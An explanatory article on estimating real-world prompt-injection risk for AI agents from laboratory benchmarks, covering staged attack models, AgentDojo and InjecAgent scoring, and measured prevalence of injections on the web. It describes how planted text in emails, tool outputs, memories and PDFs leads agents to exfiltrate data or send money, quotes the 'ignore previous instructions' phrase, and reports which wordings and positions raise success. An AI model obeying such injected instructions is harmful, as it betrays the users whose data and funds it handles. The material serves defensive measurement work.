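# Estimating real-world attack rates on AI agents from laboratory benchmarks that test only part of the attack

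## What a laboratory attack rate measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result, and keeps calling tools until the task is finished. The request and the tool results all reach the model as text, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by writing text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text, usually to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants the text in a web page, shared document, email or other content that the agent will read while working for someone else.

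Researchers measure how well agents resist attacks by attacking them many times and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. An ASR of 10% rarely means that one in ten attacks on the product would succeed, because most tests cover only part of the attack. They start with the malicious text already in front of the model and stop once the agent has acted, whereas a real attacker has to get the text there and may also have to get the result past a human. Estimating the real risk requires numbers for the parts of the attack that the test skipped.

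### One planted email, five stages

Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model). An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions and forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. If the attacker wanted private files instead, the email would have to pass five stages.

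The first is *delivery*, which means the email must enter the text that the model reads. A spam filter may discard it, or the user may ask only about messages from one colleague. The second is *filtering* by software that looks for attacks. A filter can scan what the model reads or check what it is about to do. Anthropic uses both kinds in some products, with probes that inspect tool results and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a filter of the second kind, a guard model placed just before the agent's tools run.

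*Compliance* means the model starts to follow the planted instruction, for example by searching the user's drive. *Completion* means it finds the right files, attaches them and sends them to the right address. *Approval*, the last stage, means the user permits the harmful action or the agent never asks for permission.

The end-to-end rate is the probability that one launched attack passes every stage and does harm. It equals the product of the shares that survive each stage, provided that each share is measured only among attacks that survived the earlier stages. For example, suppose half of the emails reach the model, 20% of those get past the filters, the model starts to obey 30% of the remainder, it completes the task in 80% of those cases, and users let half of the completed attempts through. The end-to-end rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.2%. A laboratory that tests only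 compliance and completion would report 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, for the same agent and email.

### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent score an attack

AgentDojo has four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks (97 in all, such as paying a bill) and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals (27 in all, such as sending a security code to a stranger). Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases (240 + 105 + 140 + 144). The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It is still heavily used, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports running 13 models on it.

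For each case, the software looks up which tools the user's task requires and writes the malicious text into the outputs of those tools, so an agent that does the task properly will read it. In the standard attack, the text poses as an important message from the user, asking the agent to do another job first. After the agent runs, a short program checks whether it has achieved the attacker's goal, for instance whether the money has moved. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. ASR here is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. It was 47.7% for GPT-4o, the model that Debenedetti and colleagues studied most closely.

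That figure counts an attack as successful only if the agent both follows the injected instructions and completes the attacker's task. Command R+, a weaker model that solved 25% of the user tasks with no attack present, had an attack success rate of 0.95%. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that weak models often look safe because they fail to complete the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. One goal in the travel setting, which combines booking the most expensive hotel in Paris with emailing out the user's personal details, never succeeded against GPT-4o. The agent often did one half and not the other, which is scored the same as a refusal. In the Slack setting the success rate was 92%, so the average of 47.7% is a poor description of both that setting and the travel goal.

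Researchers can add a classifier that scans each tool output and aborts the run when it detects an injection. One such detector lowered the attack success rate to about 8%, but its false alarms stopped many legitimate tasks.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a narrower part of the attack. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one "review" is an instruction to book an appointment. The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and received the planted text, and it measures what the agent does next. For the 30 instructions that do direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, the attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. For the other 32, which steal private data, the agent must fetch the data and then send it to the attacker. GPT-4 generates made-up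 data for the first step to return.

The two-step cases offer one of the few ASRs that can be broken down by step. With a standard agent prompt, GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and, having fetched it, sent it on in 97.7%, for a combined rate of 31.9%. Nearly all the failures came at the first step, at least in attacks this short.

Some choices made in building InjecAgent favour the attacker. About 30% of the draft instructions lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as which currency to sell Bitcoin for, and Zhan and colleagues filled it in. This was reasonable because they wanted to measure the agent's resistance, not the attacker's carelessness. But real attackers often do not know which tools the victim's agent has, and some of their attacks will fail because they leave out a detail that a tool needs.

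| Stage | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Assumed, if the agent calls the tools its task requires | Assumed in every case |
| Filtering | Tested only when researchers add a filter | Ignored |
| Compliance | Tested, but not separately from completion | Tested |
| Completion | Tested by a check of the final state | Tested for one or two steps, with simulated data |
| Approval | Ignored | Ignored |

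### Two questions and many denominators

Readers tend to take an ASR as the answer to one of two questions. One is how likely an attack is to succeed once somebody launches it, which is the end-to-end rate. The other is how often users come to harm. That is the incident rate, the number of harmful events per unit of use, and it depends on the attackers as much as on the agent:

incidents per million sessions = attacks launched per million sessions × end-to-end rate

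With 100 attacks per million sessions and the 1.2% success rate from the email example, users suffer 1.2 incidents per million sessions. If attackers find that agents are profitable targets and send a hundred times as many emails, the figure rises to 120, even though the agent is no weaker than before. A low incident rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is robust, because attackers may not have targeted it yet.

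Neither question can be answered from a benchmark ASR alone, though it is easy to misread one as answering both. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser environments when the company's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this under a headline saying that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. The result is good, especially because Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack. But the 129 environments were not a random sample of what agents encounter on the web. Even if they had been, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of environments, at 95% confidence.

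An attack rate can change greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In a test reported in the September card, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, without the probes that look for injections, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 77.5%. The scenario rate can't be calculated from the attempt rate alone. If every attempt had had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40. Nine were never broken, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

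A model's score can also include requests that another model answered. When a classifier flags a request for dangerous cybersecurity content, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, that happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore a fair measurement of the product as configured, but weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. In the same test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September. The September runs were the first to include this handover, which probably explains at least part of the rise.

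Other choices, such as which cases to count, are easier to miss. Zhan and colleagues exclude garbled or otherwise invalid answers from their main figures. If an agent produces valid output half of the time, an ASR of 24% on their measure is 12% of all cases. In a post about browser agents, Anthropic reported an ASR of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, computed as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. If a model encountered only one in ten of the attacks that people launched, the ASR would be 0.14% of all launched attacks.

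Attack rates for a deployed product can use even more denominators. For example, an email assistant might have 10,000 users and 200,000 sessions in a month. Attackers send 2,000 planted emails, five to each of 400 users, and 40 of the emails succeed, against 32 different people. The attack succeeds in 2% of attempts. It harms 8% of targeted users and 0.32% of all users, and there are 200 incidents per million sessions. All four figures are accurate, so a vendor and a journalist could report different rates for the same attacks.

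### Why the error can run in either direction

A barrier that the test skipped can only lower the true rate, sometimes by a great deal, because no stage lets through more attacks than reach it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search a large collection of documents and show the model only the best matches. Most earlier evaluations had assumed that the malicious text was among those matches. In 11 standard collections, natural queries never retrieved malicious text that had not been tailored to the search. An untailored attack on such a system therefore has an end-to-end success rate close to zero, however the model would have responded to the text. Anthropic adds that its automated attackers can practise on the test scenarios themselves and make many attempts without risking detection, which real attackers usually cannot do.

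But a laboratory test also fixes things that a real attacker can vary, such as the wording of the injection. Against GPT-4o in AgentDojo, an injection that simply began with "TODO" succeeded in 3.7% of cases, compared with 47.7% for the "important message". In InjecAgent, adding one sentence that told the model to ignore all previous instructions raised the rate against GPT-4 from 24% to 47%. The largest increase was in Gray Swan's coding test, where a stronger version of the attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks, raised the rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%. Both versions were tested on the same 40 scenarios, without probes. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and not as a picture of what to expect in the wild, which seems fair, but the result shows that 2.68% was not an upper limit.

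Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. On another Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with 15. Attackers can also use a channel that nobody tested. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) planted instructions in several places and found that DeepSeek Chat carried out none of the 24 attacks that arrived through its stored memory, but all 8 that arrived in a tool's output. The samples are small, but a team that had tested only the memory channel would have reported an attack rate of zero.

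Delivery alone can make a benchmark's ASR too high or too low as an estimate of the real-world rate. Chang and colleagues found that untailored text never came up in a search, but text engineered for retrieval came up nearly every time. Discounting the ASR almost to nothing because of the first result would therefore be a serious mistake against a competent attacker. Success also depends on where the injection appears in a tool's output. In AgentDojo, injections near the end succeeded up to 70% of the time against GPT-4o, so an attacker who can influence the position, for example because the tool sorts its results by date, may do better than the benchmark's average.

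Leaving out the user's approval can also make the benchmark figure too high or too low. A careful user may refuse an action that the model was ready to take, which makes the figure too high. But InjecAgent counted an attack as a failure when Claude 2 declined to grant access to a smart lock without the user's confirmation, and a busy user who was used to such requests might have clicked yes.

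## Dividing an attack into measurable stages

Analysts divided attacks into stages long before AI agents existed. US military doctrine breaks targeting into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), called a "kill chain" because the whole operation fails if any step does. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They were dealing with well-funded groups that attacked their targets repeatedly.

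Hutchins and colleagues' Cyber Kill Chain has seven phases. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), hides malicious code in something like a PDF (weaponization), sends it (delivery) and gets the code to run (exploitation). The code installs a remote-access program (installation), which connects to the attacker's server (command and control). Only then can the attacker start stealing or damaging data (actions on objectives). The order is fixed, so a defender who finds an intruder at one phase can assume the earlier phases succeeded. The later phases are harder to learn about, because a blocked attack never reaches them. Hutchins and colleagues therefore advised defenders to study failed attacks too. In their example, defenders block a delivery in December and, in doing so, discover an exploit they had no defence against. The attackers use the exploit again in March with a different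 delivery method.

ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE started in 2013, is more detailed but has no fixed order. Its *tactics* are goals, such as obtaining passwords, and its *techniques* are ways to achieve them. MITRE's October 2026 *Updates* list 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks. The categories can change, as when the April 2026 *Updates* split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment". According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a single intrusion may not involve every tactic, so multiplying the rates for all 15 would make no sense. An analyst has to choose one route through the catalogue and then find a probability for each step, perhaps from structured estimates like those in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

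### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapted the model to attacks on applications built around language models. They call such attacks promptware and divide them into seven steps:

1. Initial access: the malicious text enters the model's input (prompt injection).
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do things it would normally refuse (jailbreaking).
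3. Reconnaissance: the model looks up which data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in a memory or document and returns in later sessions.
5. Command and control: the model fetches new instructions from the attacker over the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the data, the money or whatever else the attack was for.

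Brodt and colleagues note that attackers can skip steps, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they do not claim that the boundaries between steps "are always sharp". An attacker can skip jailbreaking if they only want something that the model does routinely, such as forwarding an email, and can skip reconnaissance if they already know the application. Among 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, Brodt and colleagues found none with more than five steps, and only two in which the model itself kept fetching new commands.

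This makes multiplying success rates across the seven steps a poor way to estimate risk. If an attacker can skip a step, including its failure rate would make the risk look too low. We can't calculate the rates from the 36 cases either, because they are mostly demonstrations that worked, with no count of the attempts that failed at each step. The attacks did get longer over time. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three steps, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 had at least four. But the added steps are mostly persistence and lateral movement, which increase the harm without making the attack less likely to work.

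For estimating risk, every successful attack should have to pass through each stage, and each stage should end in an event that can be logged. The five stages of the planted-email attack meet both requirements fairly well.

| Stage | Event that shows the attack has passed | Cyber Kill Chain | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The text appears in the model's input | Delivery | Initial access |
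| Filtering | No filter blocks the text or the action | No separate phase | Partly in initial access |
| Compliance | The agent takes a first step for the attacker | Exploitation | Privilege escalation, if needed |
| Completion | The agent finishes the attacker's task | Installation to actions on objectives | Actions on objective |
| Approval | The user allows the action, or the agent never asks | No separate phase | No separate step |

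A product may need different stages. If one filter scans incoming text and another checks outgoing tool calls, there are two filtering stages, one before compliance and one after.

### Multiplying the rates

Written as conditional probabilities, with a vertical bar for "given that", the product from the email example is

P(harm) = P(delivered) × P(unfiltered | delivered) × P(complies | delivered, unfiltered) × P(completes | all of these) × P(approved | all of these)

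Multiplying the stage rates gives the share of all emails sent that do harm, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If an attacker sends 10,000 emails, 5,000 reach the model, 1,000 of those get past the filters, and 120 of those do harm, the product is 5,000/10,000 × 1,000/5,000 × 120/1,000 = 120/10,000, or 1.2%. The stages don't have to be independent, since each rate is calculated only from emails that got through the earlier stages.

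*Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses a product of this kind for attacks that plant a false memory in an assistant. It multiplies the share of attempts that write the memory, the share of written memories that the assistant later retrieves, and the share of retrieved memories that the assistant uses. For one type of retrieval, the paper borrows the last rate from tests of another type and writes the formula with an "approximately equal" sign. That sign is appropriate because the memories that one search method finds may not resemble those that another finds.

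Borrowing a rate is riskier when it was measured across all attacks but the estimate needs the rate among attacks that get past an earlier stage. Suppose an attacker sends 800 crude injections and 200 subtle ones. With no filter, the model obeys 10% of the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones, so a laboratory would report that it obeys 200 of the 1,000, or 20%. Now suppose a filter lets through 5% of the crude injections and 80% of the subtle ones.

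| Injections | Sent | Pass the filter | Pass the filter and are obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 800 | 40 | 4 |
| Subtle | 200 | 160 | 96 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

The filter passes 20% of the injections. Multiplying this by the 20% success rate measured in the laboratory gives 4%, but the true rate is 10%. The model obeys half of the injections that get through, because the filter mainly removes ones the model would have ignored anyway.

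Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can also overestimate the true rate. Suppose the attacker sends 500 blunt commands, which the model follows 60% of the time, and 500 vague ones, which it follows 10% of the time. A filter that passes 10% of the blunt commands and 60% of the vague ones lets 350 through, and the model follows 60 of them. The true rate is therefore 6% of the 1,000 commands sent, but multiplying the filter's overall pass rate by the model's overall rate of following commands without the filter (both 35%) gives about 12%.

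The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) likewise concludes that, for safety layers in general, only deployment data can show whether earlier layers make later ones perform better. In its invented example, two later layers succeed in 90% and 92% of cases if earlier filtering makes no difference, and in 94% and 96% if it helps. Both succeed in about 83% of cases without that help and 90% with it. The paper calls the lower figures conservative, but this is true only if filtering never leaves harder cases for the later layers, and against attackers it often will. A later section covers safeguards that fail together.

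The direct solution is to switch on every safeguard, log each stage, and calculate each stage's rate only among the attacks that reached that stage. But a good safeguard leaves few attacks to study for the later stages. If a filter stops 99% of injections, a test of 10,000 leaves only about 100 for measuring compliance, and fewer still for measuring completion.

Analysts also need to check which stages a published rate already includes. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) plants text in the output of the first, second or a later tool that a task requires, and divides the successes by all 20 scenarios. An agent that stops before it reaches the tool therefore counts as having resisted, and multiplying this rate by a separate delivery rate would count some of the same failures twice. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer,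 avoids this problem by reporting two rates. One measures only how the agent responds to the injection, and the other also requires the agent to reach the page that contains it. The gap between these rates came largely from agents that failed to reach the page, so it will probably shrink as agents improve. Two newer agents had attack success rates of 42% and 50% on the test that includes reaching the page.

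### Following a marker from stage to stage

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang tries to record where each attack stops. The planted text told the agent to send a report to the attacker's address and contained a unique marker, the word SECRET followed by eight characters. Software searched every tool call for the marker and recorded how far it got. An attack reaches *Exposed* when the marker appears in a tool's result, *Persisted* when the agent writes it into memory, *Relayed* when a second agent reads it from there, and *Executed* when it appears in an outgoing tool call. Attacks on a single agent can skip the two middle stages.

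Wang made 950 runs with five models in March and April 2026. Of these, 764 used text and 186 belonged to a later test built mainly around PDF files. The text runs included 256 controls with no attack, 80 attacks against added defences and 428 attacks without defences. Exposure was 100% in the attacked text runs because Wang always put the marker in a memory record or tool result that the agent's task required it to read. Wang concludes that the differences in safety between models all arise after exposure. With exposure fixed at 100%, they could not have arisen earlier, so the result is not evidence that attacks are easy to deliver.

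The undefended text runs gave these results, as successful attacks out of attempts:

| How the attack entered | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Tool output | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Web page, passed on by one agent to another | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
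| Text asking the agent to raise its own permissions | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

DeepSeek's rate was 0 of 24 through memory (95% confidence interval 0% to 14%) and 8 of 8 through tool output (68% to 100%). The intervals are far apart despite the small samples, and the memory result held in three batches over 17 days. But the intervals only cover repeats of the same few attacks. All the tasks involved summarising a document and emailing the result, the injections were undisguised, and Wang used the setting that makes a model's answers vary least. The 24 memory runs were therefore near-copies of each other, which makes them much weaker evidence than 24 different attacks would be.

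DeepSeek's overall rate was 25% (17 of 68), but this number depends on how many runs Wang happened to give each row of the table. Giving the four rows equal weight would raise it to 51%, with no change in the model.

The two-agent runs show what recording each stage adds to a single success rate. GPT-5-mini wrote the marker into memory in 3 of 20 runs, and all three attacks then ran to completion. The later stages therefore had a 100% pass rate, but with only three runs, the confidence interval extends down to 44%. The two Claude models never wrote the marker into memory in 40 runs, so these runs don't show how Claude would have handled a poisoned memory from another agent.

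Part of the PDF test filled this gap. When GPT-4o-mini read the file and wrote the memory, Claude Haiku, as the second agent, carried out the attack in 2 of 3 runs (21% to 94%). Wang suggests that Claude removes malicious instructions when it writes but does not resist them when it reads. This doesn't fit the first row of the table well, since the Claude models also read poisoned memories there and never obeyed in 40 runs. The wording that GPT-4o-mini passed on may matter more than whether Claude is reading or writing, but three runs are too few to tell.

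Stage records also help explain a success rate of zero. In the PDF test, no attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded, but the model never opened the file in any of its 18 runs. The success rate alone would have made it look secure. In some DeepSeek runs, the agent finished the user's task first and carried out the attack up to 12 steps after reading it. A test with a short step limit would have counted some of these successful attacks as failures.

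Stage records can also show why a defence fails. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, three defences, used separately or together, left the success rate at 100% for attacks through tool output and attacks between agents. One defence, for example, checked the agent's outgoing queries, but the injection was in the incoming results. Relying on the marker can also misclassify runs. A model that quotes the marker while refusing would count as compromised, although Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such case. An agent could also paraphrase the malicious instruction and drop the marker, and the software would wrongly record that the attack had stopped.

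### Attacks that fade and attacks that persist

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), researchers at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, made a similar measurement on a working product in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The product is a research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. The researchers tested 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 at the first summary, the refinement and the final report.

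In the eight scenarios where the user made the harmful request directly, the average score rose slightly, from 0.42 at the first summary to 0.44 in the final report. In the other 14 scenarios, the malicious text was in the search results, and the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Each of the two later steps left about two thirds of the previous score (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17). The paper describes the 68% and 65% as reductions, but its scores fit only if those are the percentages that remained.

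Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assistant's later steps offer some protection against indirect attacks and may amplify direct ones. The evidence for protection is much stronger. A language model did most of the scoring, and its average score on a sample of 99 final reports was 0.27, compared with 0.30 from people. That gap is larger than the whole rise measured for direct attacks, so it is safer to conclude only that the later steps did not weaken them. The two groups are also hard to compare because the attackers' goals differed. Half of the direct scenarios asked about making methamphetamine, while several of the indirect ones tried to insert an irrelevant link or phrase, which editing tends to remove.

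These scores cannot go directly into the product formula. The scoring model could award half a point for a partial success, so an average of 0.17 does not mean that 17% of attacks succeeded. The tests also skipped delivery. Ghosh and colleagues put the malicious text straight into the search results, because if a planted document had failed, they would not have known whether the search had not returned it or the model had not followed it. This is sensible for testing one component, but text that has to rank well in a search may need different wording, and the model may respond differently to it.

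### When a benchmark rate is an upper bound

Estimating the end-to-end rate requires a rate for every stage, and often at least one is missing. The benchmark's attack success rate can still serve as an upper bound if the real attacks are the same as the tested ones, the attacker tries once, there is only one path to the model, and the untested stages can only stop an attack. Under these conditions, any attack that does harm would also have succeeded in the laboratory, so the end-to-end rate cannot be higher than the laboratory rate. This holds even if the stages are not independent. In the example with crude and subtle injections, the model obeyed half of the injections that passed the filter, but that was only 10% of all injections sent, below the laboratory rate of 20%.

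"The same attacks" must mean the same mix of attacks against the same agent. If the attacker in that example learns that crude injections fail and sends only subtle ones, 80% pass the filter and the model follows 60% of those. The end-to-end rate is 48%, more than twice the supposed maximum. Real attackers choose their own mix, and they have a strong incentive to choose one that succeeds more often than the benchmark's.

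The bound on the success rate of a single attempt does not apply to a campaign of repeated attempts against the same person. One planted email in the original example had a 1.2% chance of success, compared with a laboratory rate of 24%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be just over 24% after 23 emails to the same person and 70% after 100. Attempts are rarely independent, so the real numbers will differ.

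A bound for one attack path does not cover the others, and success rates can differ widely between paths even for the same model. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes four types of attack that manipulate the web environment, such as pop-ups. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with the malicious content in at most 5.4% of cases for any of these types, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. But what the benchmark calls direct prompt injection fully succeeded in about 33% of cases against each model. If an attacker can use several paths at once, the sum of their rates is a safe upper bound, while an average is too low. The sum is useful only if somebody has tested every path.

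The last condition fails when a later stage changes the attack and makes it stronger. Wang's PDF test has two possible examples, both from groups of three runs. In the first, GPT-4o-mini was the second agent. It carried out the attack in all three runs when DeepSeek had written the memory, perhaps because DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, but in none when another copy of GPT-4o-mini had written it. In the second, Wang hid the instruction in tiny white text, and the PDF text extractor moved it to the front of the document. One of three attacks on GPT-4o-mini then succeeded, compared with none when the instruction was visible at the end.

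Attacks that spread cause a different problem, because one success can harm many people. Brodt and colleagues include a 2024 demonstration, the Morris II worm, in which an email assistant copied the malicious prompt into its outgoing messages and infected other users' assistants. The expected number of victims per launched email can then be greater than one, even if each email is unlikely to work.

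## Delivery: how often malicious content reaches the model

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent put the malicious text where the agent is sure to read it, so their delivery rate is effectively 100%. To estimate a realistic rate, analysts need to distinguish three quantities. *Prevalence* is the share of pages, emails or documents that contain an injection. *Exposure* is how often an agent opens an item that contains one while working for a user. *Entry* is the share of those cases in which the injection ends up in the text that the model reads. These quantities differ because an agent may never open a page that contains an injection, or may open it but discard the part with the injection before the model reads it.

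Researchers have measured the prevalence of malicious content on the public web fairly well. They know much less about agents' exposure to it. Whether the content on a page enters the model's input depends mainly on how the product converts the page into that input.

### Prevalence on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. They checked the matches, partly by hand, and discarded tutorials and news articles that only quoted such phrases. With some additions from two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.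 Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common one, which tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

In Common Crawl, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages had a confirmed injection, or about 8 per million. This rate excludes 2,046 of the 11,722 pages, which came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. Including them would slightly overstate the prevalence, because Khodayari and colleagues searched those sources only for pages that matched the phrases and so have no count of the clean pages there.

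That figure is less precise than it looks because the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, and the worst host in the full dataset had 2,180 injections. Including or leaving out one large job board could move the estimate far outside the 95% confidence interval of about 7.9 to 8.2 per million, which assumes that each page is an independent draw. The search also missed disguised injections and those in other languages, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

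As a count of attacks on users, however, it is far too high. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose, sometimes assigning more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 2,356 |
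| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these come from site owners who want to keep AI scrapers away from their content. The last row is the better starting point for estimating the risk of data theft. It amounts to at most one page in 120 million, about a thousandth of the overall rate. The first row includes another 141 pages with commands such as deleting a database table, and adding them brings the total to roughly 0.13 pages per million.

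Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was a real injection, and finished with a human review. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI search results, instructions for AI summaries, and attempts to keep agents out. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and some looked like experiments. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

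Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Part of it may reflect changes in which pages the archive included. At the same pace, the number would triple in a year. Starting from 0.13 pages per million, the rate would then be about 0.4 per million, so the growth matters more as a sign of attackers' interest than for its immediate effect on exposure.

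*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a better idea of what the malicious pages look like. It describes thirteen cases from the company's monitoring data. In one, a scam shop selling "military glasses" hid instructions telling an AI advertising reviewer to approve its page. Unit 42 found a page with 24 such attempts, which hid the text in different ways. In another case, two websites told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

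Unit 42 classified 14.2% of the attackers' aims as data destruction, while commands of this sort make up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is probably mainly because a security company comes across more malicious sites than a general web archive does. Unit 42 also gives no totals. Its cases are good evidence that people are attempting payment fraud against agents, but they can't be used to estimate how often. They also don't show that the attempts succeed, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the advertising trick worked on a deployed system. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found real injections by hunting for them, which makes its findings a poor basis for estimating rates too.

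### From pages that exist to pages that agents open

If 8 of every million pages contain an injection, agents would meet 8 injections per million visits only if they opened pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. Suppose the rate is 1 per million pages on popular sites and 8 per million elsewhere. An agent that makes 90% of its visits to popular sites would meet 1.7 injections per million visits.

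The user's task also affects exposure. Sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had higher rates, even in some of the more popular groups, while banking and air travel sites had lower rates. An agent that compares prices or looks for jobs may therefore encounter more injections than one that books flights, even if both visit only well-known sites.

But exposure could be higher than the archive suggests, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login. It therefore contains no inboxes, no private documents and little social media, which are the places where an outsider can most easily put text in front of a particular person. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, about 80% of the injections came from site operators and only 1.4% from comments and other user interactions. The share from users would probably be higher if the archive covered the places where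 most people post.

An archive also tends to miss pages that exist only briefly. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that, where a copy from a year earlier existed, 66% of those copies already contained an injection. But a monthly crawl would usually miss a scam page that is online for three days, so the archive makes injections look more permanent than they are and may miss many of the malicious ones.

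The best evidence on exposure comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, took every page that the agent's injection classifier had flagged, about 603,000, and added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote twice on each page and kept those with at least four of the six votes. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

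The 5.3% is a share of pages that had already looked suspicious, not of all the pages the agent visited. Calculating a rate per visit requires the total number of pages the agent read. The confirmed pages would be 58 per million if that total was one billion, and 5.8 per million if it was ten billion. The Common Crawl figure lies between these two rates, so these data do not show whether agents encounter injections more or less often than a random sample of pages would suggest.

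Even with the total, 58,036 would be a count of different pages, not encounters. The researchers removed duplicates, so a page that a thousand users' agents opened would normally count once. The count averages about 150 new pages a day over the 386 days of collection. The agent probably encountered injections more often than that, since the classifier must have missed some and the researchers took only a sample of the pages that matched phrases. But the count also includes pranks and anti-scraping messages, because the three models looked for any instruction meant to redirect an agent.

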